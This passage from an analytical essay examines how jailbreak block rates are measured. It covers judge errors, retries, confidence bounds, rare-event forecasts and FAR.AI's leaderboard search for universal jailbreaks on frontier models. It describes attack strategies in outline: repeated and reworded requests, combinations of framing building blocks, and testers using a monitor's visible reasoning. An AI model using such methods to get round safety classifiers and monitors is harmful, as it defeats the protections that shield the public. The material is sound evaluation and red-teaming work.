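where *h* is a helpfulness score and *s* a safety score, both between 0 and 1. With some invented scores, a complete set of dangerous instructions might get *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal with *h* = 0.2 and *s* = 1 earns 0.2, and a useful overview with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 earns 0.6. The model learns to prefer the overview.

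A grader that can only label answers as refusal or compliance has no suitable label for that overview. Labeling it compliance makes a model that did exactly what its developer wanted appear jailbroken. But if the grader labels such overviews as refusals, it will miss the ones that include one operational detail too many, which are the failures a tester most wants to find.

Yuan and colleagues instead marked every answer as safe or unsafe, and scored helpfulness from 1 to 4 only among the safe ones. For wrongdoing, OpenAI's test is "meaningful facilitation", or whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. On about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT use, the new training made answers to dual-use requests safer and left answers to openly malicious ones about as safe as before. The graders applied OpenAI's own policy, so the results measure how well the models followed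 that policy. Someone who thinks the policy allows too much could count some of the "safe" answers as jailbreaks.

### Was the answer any good?

Even expert graders find it hard to tell whether dangerous instructions would work, and a model judge may not know enough to spot a plausible mistake. Researchers at ETH Zurich and the University of Pennsylvania got around this by testing questions with known answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions about mathematics and biology, then tried eight jailbreaks to get the answers back. They used three methods to produce the refusals:

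- a standing instruction not to discuss the subject;
- extra training on examples of refusing it;
- rewording school mathematics so that it seemed to be about bombs or drugs, which set off the model's existing safety training.

Suppose the unrestricted model answers a share *B* of the questions correctly, and the jailbroken model gets a share *J* right among those it doesn't refuse. The jailbreak tax is the fraction of ability lost:

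tax = (*B* − *J*) / *B*.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. One jailbreak reduced its accuracy to about 8%, a tax of 91%. The highest tax in the study was 92%. On the reworded problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered more than 99% of the time under some jailbreaks, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%. Simply countermanding the instruction to refuse did not reduce accuracy, so the jailbreaks themselves caused the loss, not the restriction.

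How often a jailbreak got an answer was a poor guide to how good the answer was, so two attacks with the same success rate could differ enormously in how useful their answers were to an attacker. For most attacks, the jailbreak tax (the loss in answer quality caused by the jailbreak) was about the same across Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that more capable models did lose less accuracy when jailbroken. They tried 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. Many of the attacks disguised the request, and the stronger models were better at understanding the disguised requests. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% under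 the strongest attack, which was automated. That attack also got at least 23 of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifier on every protected model tested.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Nikolić and colleagues compared different sizes of one older family of models, mostly using attacks from academic papers, whereas most of Anthropic's jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each set of questions and kept the best score, which raises the measured ability of the jailbroken model. A determined attacker would probably experiment in the same way, but would find it harder to tell which way worked best without an answer key. Both teams found that the loss of ability varies greatly between attacks and that the best attacks cause almost none.

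Jailbreaks still reduce a model's ability on harder work. Across Anthropic's models, the average loss was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test of a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals lost 40% on average under a subset of the jailbreaks. Real attacks usually take many steps, so multiple-choice questions may understate the loss in practice. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on lost ability when they argue that a model is safe to release. That seems right, since an attacker can choose the jailbreak that reduces ability the least. The advice is also more credible because it makes Anthropic's own safeguards look weaker.

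### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Suppose that everyone agrees what a success is and a model judge does the counting. The judge will still make mistakes. Let *s* be the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average,

observed rate = *s* × TPR + (1 − *s*) × FPR.

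If 1% of attacks on a well-defended model succeed, a judge that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of failures will give an observed success rate of 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0288, or 2.88%, nearly three times the true rate. In 10,000 attempts, the judge would flag 90 real successes and 198 failures, so more than two-thirds of the jailbreaks it counts would be failed attempts.

If the developer then cuts the true rate tenfold, to 0.1%, the same judge gives a rate of 2.09%, so a large improvement looks small. The judge can also underestimate the rate, giving 46% when half of all attempts succeed.

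Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

*s* = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This recovers the 1% exactly, but only if the judge's error rates are known precisely. If the judge actually flags 2.5% of failed attempts, an observed rate of 2.88% means the true rate is about 0.4%. To measure a false positive rate of 2% to within half a percentage point, people would have to grade roughly 3,000 failed attempts by hand. So for a model that is rarely jailbroken, it may be easier to have people reread every answer the judge flags, plus a sample of those it doesn't.

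Published checks show that judges can miss many harmful answers or wrongly flag harmless ones. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A specialised classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three general-purpose model judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful answer changed a model judge's verdict in 57% to 100% of cases. A jailbreak can affect how an answer is presented as well as what it contains, so an attacker could cause a wrong verdict without intending to.

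*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a better result for one judge, which agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers. All five mistakes overstated the attacker's success. But a judge can have high overall agreement and still be useless. Bin Safi gave eight judges the same 900 answers and the same four categories, and one judge never used the category for compliance, yet agreed with the reference judge 78% of the time. A simple count of how often it used each category would have exposed the problem. On Bin Safi's main sets of answers, the choice of judge changed the reported compliance rate by a factor of 22 to 25. Without the three worst judges, the factor was still 1.7 to 2.8.

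*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends correcting success rates for the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. This is better than no correction, but precision depends on how often attempts succeed. In the paper's worked example, the judge's precision is 98% when half of attempts succeed and 31% when 1% do. A precision figure measured on an easily broken model would therefore be too high for a model that resists most attempts.

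### When can two success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two attack success rates is meaningful when the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately. They liken violating the first condition to running a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one.

Chouldechova and colleagues found an uneven comparison between two published jailbreaks, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, researchers had generated 392 answers to each harmful request and picked the most promising one. For the second, they had generated only one. At a 1% chance per try, 392 independent tries succeed at least once 98% of the time, so the first method had a large advantage. Chouldechova and colleagues then put unmodified harmful requests to the small Llama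 2 chat model fifty times each, with its answers set to vary widely, and obtained at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the success credited to jailbreak techniques may have come from repeated tries.

Using the same judge for both systems doesn't guarantee an accurate comparison, because the judge may misclassify answers in one model's style more often than in another's. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet it reports failure rates of 46% and 60%. This would happen if the judge had a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second. In practice, an earlier study found that its judges often misclassified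 one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of answering as harmful behaviour, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to define exactly what they are measuring and to report the judge's error rates separately for each model and each type of attack. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that their diagnosis is qualitative and doesn't tell a reader how much weight a particular result deserves. That criticism is largely fair, although the judge-error formula does give the size of one distortion when the error rates are known. Red-teaming can also be worthwhile without producing a rate, because one confirmed answer that gives an attacker real help proves that a vulnerability exists, however many attempts it took.

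## What does a 99 percent block rate show?

Even with a perfect judge, a block rate of 99% can mean several things, because it depends on which attempts the tester counted:

- *Repeats of one prompt.* The tester sends the same text 1,000 times and the safeguards stop it 990 times. This result covers that wording only.
- *Variants of one technique.* The tester rewords the prompt or applies it to different tasks, and the safeguards stop 99% of the versions. Another technique may still work every time.
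- *All known techniques.* The tester collects 500 published and privately reported jailbreaks, and the safeguards stop 495. An attacker who reads the same sources can use the five that work.
- *Real harmful traffic.* The developer estimates that its safeguards stop 99% of the harmful requests that users send. If 9,900 out of 10,000 such requests are crude and 100 are skilful, safeguards that stop every crude request and no skilful one reach 99%.

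The figure for real traffic is also the hardest to measure, because the developer has to find the harmful requests that its safeguards missed.

An average success rate across versions of an attack can hide a wide spread, and an attacker who can find the most effective version has no reason to use the others. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that one success rate for an attack is incomplete unless testers also report how it varies across versions of that attack.

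Testers also differ in what they count. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published success rates usually give the share of goals achieved, such as obtaining a phishing page, rather than the share of attacks that worked. Suppose a tester tries each of 100 goals 50 times, succeeding once on each of 40 goals and never on the rest. The tester has achieved 40% of the goals even though the safeguards blocked 99.2% of the attempts.

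### Retries, rewording and bans

If each attempt gets through with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At a block rate of 99%, *p* is 0.01. The table gives the attacker's chance of at least one success at that rate and two others.

| Block rate per try | 10 tries | 69 tries | 300 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
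| 99% | 9.6% | 50% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 6.7% | 26% |

Repeating a request works on real models too, at least on small and old ones. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak. None succeeded on a single try. After 100 tries each, a model judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and an informal manual check found about 42%.

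Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes would report at least one success for 39.5% of requests after 50 tries each, even if every attempt had failed.

The retry formula doesn't apply when attempts aren't independent. If an attacker has 100 phrasings of a request, of which one always works and 99 never do, a phrasing picked at random has a 1% chance of working. Sending that same phrasing 300 times doesn't raise the chance. Trying a new phrasing each time succeeds within 69 tries 69% of the time, compared with 50% for independent tries with a 1% chance each, and always succeeds by the hundredth.

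Real models seem to fall somewhere between these cases. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had one model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to disguise them. Plain rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the small open model Phi-4, the estimated chance rose from less than one in a million to 19%. An attacker therefore does best to vary the wording and repeat the more promising versions.

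*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, found that some requests succeeded on nearly every try, while a long tail of others rarely did. This variation matters because two systems with the same block rate on one try can differ greatly in how many requests they answer after many tries. If each of 100 requests has a 1% chance of success per try, 300 tries at each will get answers to about 95 of them. If one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, 300 tries at each will get answers to only that one.

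Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this in Llama 2. The average success rate on one try stayed near 20% at most settings, but the success rate within 49 tries rose as they made the model's output more random. The extra randomness gave more requests a small chance of success instead of almost none. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of success against the number of tries, which would show such differences.

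Bans change the arithmetic in the developer's favour. Assume that each try succeeds 1% of the time and each failure carries a 5% chance of losing the account. After any one try, the attacker is still trying with probability 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405. The chance that the account ever succeeds is therefore

0.01 / (1 − 0.9405) ≈ 17%.

The attacker would need 17 such accounts to have a 95% chance of success. Bans also make a higher block rate more valuable. At a 99.9% block rate, the chance of success per account falls to about 2%. Without bans, an attacker could offset the same improvement by making ten times as many attempts.

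### How many trials support the claim?

A tester who runs *n* independent trials and sees nothing get through has not shown that the failure rate is zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

The solution is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. By this standard, showing a block rate of at least 99% takes 299 trials with no failures, and showing at least 99.9% takes about 3,000. A single failure raises the number of trials needed for 99% to 473.

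If 3 of 300 attempts get through, the observed block rate is 99%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 97.1% to 99.8%. At the lower end, nearly three times as many attacks would succeed as in the test. Resampling methods can also give a misleading interval when every attempt is blocked, because they draw only on the observed results. *Depth, Not Breadth* gives an example in which one such method put the success rate between 0% and 0%, although the exact upper bound was 3.6%.

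Comparing two strong systems takes far more data. A tester needs about 4,700 trials of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between block rates of 99% and 99.5% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the difference between 90% and 95% takes only about 430 trials of each. The better system lets through half as many attacks in both comparisons, but the first needs more trials because failures are much rarer. A developer who tests a few hundred attacks before and after a small improvement will probably learn little about its effect.

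These numbers assume that every trial adds new information. If a tester sends 30 prompts ten times each and each prompt always gives the same result, the 300 trials provide only as much information as 30. If all of them were blocked, the test would then support a block rate of at least about 90%.

### Attacks that nobody has tried yet

Confidence intervals are also valid only if future attacks resemble the sample, and attackers don't pick prompts at random. A skilled attacker studies what the safeguards blocked, changes the prompt and keeps whatever works. Testing more old attacks therefore can't put an upper limit on how often new ones will succeed.

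The July tests by Timm and colleagues show how much results depend on the choice of attacks. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks (1.8%) were universal. Experts using the same building blocks produced 231 universal jailbreaks out of 500 (46%). A developer with only the random sample could have accurately reported, with a narrow confidence interval, that over 98% of jailbreaks were not universal. The model would still have been vulnerable to the experts, who weren't even adapting their attacks to its replies.

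Tests that find no universal jailbreaks have the same weakness. None of the 1,000 random jailbreaks was universal against Fable 5, but by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of such combinations could still be universal, at 95% confidence. If the 1,000 were drawn uniformly at random from the 100 million or more possible variants, about 300,000 of those variants could be universal. The true number may well be zero, but this test can't establish that.

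To learn about adaptive attackers, a developer has to hire some and report their skill, their access, and how long they worked before they succeeded or gave up. Even then, the result applies only to attackers with roughly the same resources.

### The harmless requests in the same traffic

Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful. Safeguards that block 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the rest will block 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one in a hundred blocked requests is harmful.

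Overall accuracy is a poor measure when only one request in 10,000 is harmful, because a system that blocked nothing would still handle 99.99% of requests correctly. The block rate for harmful requests is also a poor measure on its own, because a system can reach 100% by refusing everything. A developer therefore needs to publish both the share of harmful requests the system misses and the share of harmless requests it blocks, measured at the same threshold.

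The imbalance also limits the use of bans. If 5% of blocks led to a ban, the developer in this example would close about five accounts over harmful requests and 500 over harmless ones. Banning people only after a suspicious pattern of attempts would spare many honest users.

False positives also add up over a long job. If each request in a harmless coding project has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly blocked, a 50-request project has about a 40% chance of at least one wrongful block. A programmer may find this intolerable even though the safeguards allow 99% of the requests.

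### What gets through, and what it adds up to

Two systems with the same 99% block rate can differ greatly in the severity of what they let through. Suppose each answers ten of 1,000 harmful requests. On the first system, all ten answers explain in general terms how ransomware works. On the second, nine do so and the tenth contains working ransomware that an attacker could use.

The requests that get through probably aren't a representative sample of all requests. Safeguards tend to stop clumsy attempts, so a larger share of the successes may come from skilled people, who are also better able to use the answers. Someone should therefore read and grade each success individually, which takes relatively little work when the block rate is high because there are few of them.

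A block rate for single requests is also a poor guide to the chance of completing a whole attack. Suppose an attack needs ten separate answers, and each try at an answer has an independent 1% chance of success. With one try per answer, the chance of getting all ten is 0.01¹⁰, which is practically zero. With 100 tries per answer it is about 1%, and with 300 it is about 60%.

Real attackers may not face ten separate obstacles, because a universal jailbreak that unblocks one step will usually unblock most of the others. An attacker may also need the protected model for just one difficult step and use textbooks or weaker models for the rest. In that case, the chance of getting that one answer matters most.

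To measure protection at the task level, testers can give people of a stated skill level a complete task, a time limit and a fixed number of accounts, then count how many finish. Comparing them with a group that has only other tools shows how much the protected model helped. Such trials are slow and expensive, so a developer can't run one after every patch. They are most useful before a major release, when the developer wants to know whether an attacker can do serious damage.

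### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

A model that answers billions of requests will produce failures that a test of a few thousand requests is unlikely to catch. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody observed during development is likely to become prominent at this scale. Several groups have tried to use small tests to estimate how often these rare failures occur.

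Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query in a small test set, they measured the probability *p* of a harmful output, even if the model nearly always refused. They converted each probability into a score,

−log(−log *p*),

and plotted the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such queries were. The points lay close to a straight line, which they extended to predict the most dangerous queries in a much larger set.

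Forecasts of the risk among 90,000 queries, based on a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Forecasts for the most dangerous query came that close 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they give developers false confidence.

With a tenfold error, a forecast of one failure in 10,000 queries might mean one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. The forecast could still help a developer decide whether a model that passed a small trial is ready for millions of users. But most of the forecasts covered the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later queries would come from the same source as the test queries,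 so the forecasts don't apply to attackers who adapt.

Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate the probability of rare harmful answers with fewer samples. They altered a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gave harmful answers more often. They then sampled its answers and weighted each by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the unsafe version. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's parameters, so outside testers can't use it on a closed model without the developer's help. They tested it only on small open models and single questions.

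On a single try, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 requests. With 10,000 tries per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Some of that increase may come from errors by the judge, since wrongly marking one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful would by itself produce a figure of about 63%. The judge's error rate was probably lower than that, because the same test gave only 18% for another model, Olmo 3 7B.

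Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast how retries affect an attack's success rate. Testing each request 100 times and putting its observed success rate into the retry formula tends to give too low a forecast, because a request with no successes gets a predicted chance of zero however often the attacker repeats it. Feng and colleagues instead estimated how success probabilities were spread across all the requests, which reduced the average error in predicting success after 1,000 tries from 12.04 percentage points to 1.66. They also found that an attack that did worse than another on one try could overtake it by the fifteenth.

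Other work suggests that a forecasting method that works well from 100 tries to 1,000 could go wrong at a million. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, the type of curve Feng and colleagues used fitted the data badly, because requests tended to succeed either nearly always or rarely. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the claim that success follows a clean power law in the number of tries.

Estimates get even less reliable for the rarest events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in small models. Some methods often estimated exactly zero, while another tended to estimate too high. The best choice depended on whether missed dangers or false alarms were worse. For a release decision involving dangerous capabilities, the method that overestimates seems safer.

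### The figure for Fable 5

Anthropic reported a block rate of over 99% for the Amazon technique, which could come from repeating one prompt or from testing variants of the technique. If Anthropic repeated Amazon's own prompts, the figure is almost no evidence of how the classifier would handle a reworded attack. If it tried thousands of varied versions on different pieces of code, the figure is good evidence that the classifier recognises the technique.

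To support a 99% block rate at the usual 95% confidence level, Anthropic would have needed at least 299 trials with every attempt blocked. It probably needed more, because its description of the remaining answers suggests that some attempts got through.

If each try independently has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 tries. That matters little if the answers they get are as harmless as Anthropic says, but it would be far more worrying if the jailbreak unlocked something only Fable 5 could do.

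The missing false positive rate is harder to excuse, since Anthropic admits that the rate went up. The classifier could reach a block rate of over 99% either by detecting the technique precisely or by blocking a broad area of ordinary programming that includes it.

### Why 99% can still be a large gain

If safeguards stop 99% of independent attempts with a technique that used to work every time, an attacker needs 100 tries on average instead of one. Each failed try takes time and gives the developer another chance to notice the attack. Someone who gives up after ten tries will fail about 90% of the time, and casual misusers may well give up sooner.

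The strongest objection is that attackers can automate their attempts. Feng and colleagues expect them to run thousands in parallel, and if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, at least one success in 1,000 is almost certain. The value of a 99% block rate therefore depends on how well the developer can limit the number of attempts. On a service that checks identities, watches for repeated attacks and bans accounts, raising the block rate from 50% to 99% would stop many attackers. On an open-weight model that people run privately, the same improvement might add only a little computing time to an attack.

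### What a usable claim must state

Nguyen and colleagues list the records that another researcher would need to check an attack success rate. For the block rate of a deployed system, the essentials are:

- the model version, the platform, the safeguards switched on and the date;
- which requests and techniques the testers used, how they chose them and whether they could adapt their attacks;
- whether the rate counts attempts or goals, and how many tries each goal received;
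- the number of independent trials, the number that got through and a confidence interval;
- what counted as a success, who or what judged it and how often the judge was wrong;
- the result of the same test on the old safeguards, if the claim is about a patch;
- the false positive rate on ordinary traffic;
- the severity of what got through, and how far it would take someone towards completing a whole attack;
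- any limits on retries, such as bans.

All of this can fit in a paragraph, as in this invented example for the Amazon technique: "On June 29 we tried 2,000 rewordings of the technique on the public version of Fable 5, each once and each on a different piece of code. The old safeguards stopped 700 and the new ones stopped 1,990, a block rate of 99.5% (95% interval 99.1% to 99.8%). Two outside experts read all 4,000 answers. Of the ten that got through the new safeguards, nine described flaws that Opus 4.8 also finds and one contained a working exploit. Our testers could not adapt their prompts and faced no bans. The new safeguards block 1.2% of ordinary coding requests, up from 0.8% with the old ones."

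## How can safeguards be compared across models and releases?

A well-documented block rate describes one deployment on one date, but buyers and governments usually want to know whether a model is better protected than another model or its own predecessor. Developers mostly compare a new model with their previous one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the company's July models, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It also reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks of the new system in every round of testing.

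The two statements don't conflict. A tenfold rise could take the share of harmful requests blocked from 9% to 90%, or from 0.9% to 9%, which would still let most attacks through. "Potentially harmful" activity also includes some harmless work, so a lower blocking threshold would raise the figure without improving detection. OpenAI concedes that the new measures can get in the way of benign users.

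Safeguards also have to do more with each release as models become more capable. OpenAI calls GPT-5.6 a meaningful step up in cyber capability, so a user who gets past its safeguards gains more than one who got past the old ones. A developer can therefore truthfully report better safeguards even as the danger from a jailbreak increases.

If a company publishes results for only one domain, an improvement there can also hide a decline elsewhere. When Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with its successor, Grok 4.5, their expert-built attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older model and none on the newer one. In each of the other four domains they tested, the attacks produced about as many universal jailbreaks on the newer model as on the older one, or more.

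FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that comparing a model with its predecessor shows whether it improved, but not whether it is secure by a common standard or how it compares with competitors. Its leaderboard, launched on July 29, 2026, is the most detailed public attempt to compare competing models by a common standard.

### The same attacks on four companies' models

Timm and colleagues sent their attacks through each company's API, so they tested each model together with any filters the company ran there. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of June 29, and Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 in the week of July 13.

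Of the 67 building blocks, 23 are ways of framing a request, each of which can serve as an attack by itself. Another 21 add context meant to make the model more willing, 17 change the form of the text, and 6 are scripted follow-up messages. A program assembled the 1,000 random combinations, and one experienced red-teamer built the 500 expert-guided ones, favouring blocks that tend to work. The red-teamer had to spread those 500 combinations evenly over the 23 framings and didn't tailor them to any model, so a specialist who concentrated on one target would probably do better.

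The team tried to get answers to 360 harmful requests, which it calls attacker goals, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests that would be harmful whatever reason the user gave, and half state a harmful aim openly. A jailbroken open-weight model drafted most of the 360. Two outside experts then rated each technical request, and they agreed least about chemistry and explosives, where weapons work overlaps with ordinary industry.

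As a check, the team sent every request ten times with no jailbreak. Fable 5 answered none of the 360, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15. So the companies do block nearly all of these requests, unlike many of the prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised.

Running every combination against every goal on four models would have taken more than two million conversations. The team saved money by screening in three stages, separately for each domain:

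1. Try the combination on 8 goals, and keep it if it works on at least 4.
2. Try the survivors on 24 different goals, and keep those that work on at least 12.
3. Run what is left on all 72 goals, and call it universal if it works on three-quarters of them, or 54.

The screening loses few good jailbreaks. One that works on 75% of goals would pass the first stage about 97% of the time.

### A grader that misses a quarter of the successes

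Three automated graders, all using OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-mini model, scored each answer from 0 to 1. One judged how fully the answer complied and another how relevant it was to the goal, and both scores had to reach 0.75. The third checked the answer against a list of harmful details written for that goal and required the answer to include half of them. Safe completions like GPT-5's fail this check. Nobody checked whether the answers were accurate, and because the lists came from a jailbroken DeepSeek model's answers, a correct answer that used a different method could also fail.

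To test the graders, Timm and colleagues had their red-teamers label 600 answers by hand. In the final count, the graders wrongly marked 2.3% of failed attempts as successful and missed 23.6% of successful ones. Before that count, the team re-examined only the cases where the graders and people disagreed, which can only increase the measured agreement.

At these error rates, with a quarter of the successes missed, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of the goals to reach the 75% cut-off. In biology the graders missed a third of the successes, so a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% and never count as universal. The ten biological jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 did count, though, presumably because the miss rate varies from one jailbreak to another. FAR.AI's counts are probably still too low, and a count of zero is weaker evidence in biology than in cyber, where the graders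 missed only 11% of the successes.

Timm and colleagues accept that they may have missed jailbreaks but argue that this doesn't affect the ranking, because the miss rates for Gemini (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%) were similar. That is reasonable for those two, but the miss rate for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is unknown, because the 200 hand-labelled answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no successful jailbreaks for the graders to miss.

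### What the search found, and its price

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert-built | Average spend per random find | Estimated attacker cost, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | no finds | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | no finds | over $14,200 |

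The cost ranges for Grok and Gemini leave out biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement says that an attack costing $58 drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. The technical report doesn't support that claim if "every domain" includes a universal jailbreak in biology.

The average spend per find is simply what FAR.AI spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok's cyber domain alone, it comes to $24. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the finds may be close copies. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what it would cost a careful attacker to find the first one:

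cost = price per try × tries per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor.

Their imagined attacker tries each candidate jailbreak on 8 goals and drops any that fail on more than half. The rest are tested further, to a total of 103 tries each, which is enough to distinguish reliably between success rates of 75% and 85%. Suppose each try costs 10 cents, one candidate in ten passes the first screen and one in 16 is universal (all invented figures). The attacker then makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 tries per candidate, so finding a universal jailbreak takes about 280 tries on average and costs $28.

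The redundancy factor then raises the price if the successful jailbreaks resemble one another. The team measured each pair's overlap by dividing the number of building blocks the two share by the number that appear in either, leaving out blocks common to every candidate. Ten equally good jailbreaks with no overlap count as ten, so the factor is 1. If every pair has an overlap of 0.5, the ten count as 10² / (10 + 90 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8 jailbreaks, so the factor is 5.5 and the price rises from $28 to about $154.

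This correction is open to question. If an attacker draws at random from a fixed pool in which one candidate in 16 works, the expected number of draws is the same whether the working candidates are near-copies or completely different. The factor makes more sense as an allowance for attackers who start from another pool, or for developers who can fix all the copies at once, but the figure is then harder to interpret as a simple price.

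The figure also covers only API charges, leaving out labour and lost accounts. It assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Because the first term is the price per try, a company that halved its API prices would appear to have halved its security.

The order of the models stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the screen, the cut-off for universality and several other settings, but the dollar amounts are less stable. An attacker who skips the cheap screen would pay $719 to $954 per domain for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

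### Why the two best models share a price

By the rule of three, an attacker might need to try, on average, only a third as many random candidates as FAR.AI did, which would cost an estimated $14,200. This figure is a lower bound because the pool may contain no universal jailbreak, in which case the search would never succeed.

Timm and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least this much. The bound applies to the average attacker, so some attackers could spend less. For example, if 3 in 1,000 candidates work, about one attacker in four will find a working one within the first 100.

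The bound also depends on how many candidates FAR.AI ran. If it had run ten times as many and still found nothing, the bound would have been about ten times higher, even with the same models. All the domains without finds have the same figure, including biology on Grok and Gemini. So the leaderboard doesn't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is better protected, or whether either improved on its predecessor, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no finds.

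The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a gap of more than a hundredfold between the weakest and strongest models. It compares $58, an average spend per find, with the $14,200 lower bound, which comes from a different method, the attacker estimate. When both figures come from the attacker estimate, the bound is 69 to 139 times Grok's cost, depending on the domain, and 24 to 46 times Gemini's. The true gaps may be much larger because $14,200 is a minimum, but most of these comparisons don't establish a gap of more than a hundredfold.

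### The jailbreaks that this search missed

The universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol that AI Frontiers reported seems to come from the work with UK AISI that OpenAI describes in its system card. The institute found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of testing up to launch. Some let the model carry out long tasks on its own, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They often took only hours to develop and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact.

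FAR.AI found none on the same model in the week after the system card appeared, but its test differed from UK AISI's in ways that make this less surprising. UK AISI's testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, had the exact wording of the policy it enforces, and saw immediately which label the classifiers gave each attempt. Ordinary attackers see none of this. UK AISI's testers could also change an attack after each failure, while FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance. They set the model long tasks with tools, while FAR.AI asked for written answers. By launch, OpenAI had also worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, so FAR.AI was attacking a repaired system.

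The institute expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks. Its results are strong evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol is not secure against skilled testers with inside access, but weaker evidence about outsiders, who would not get the same feedback. FAR.AI's zero applies only to outsiders who use fixed combinations of common techniques, though someone who read only the leaderboard could easily assume it applies more broadly.

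### A floor made of defences already in use

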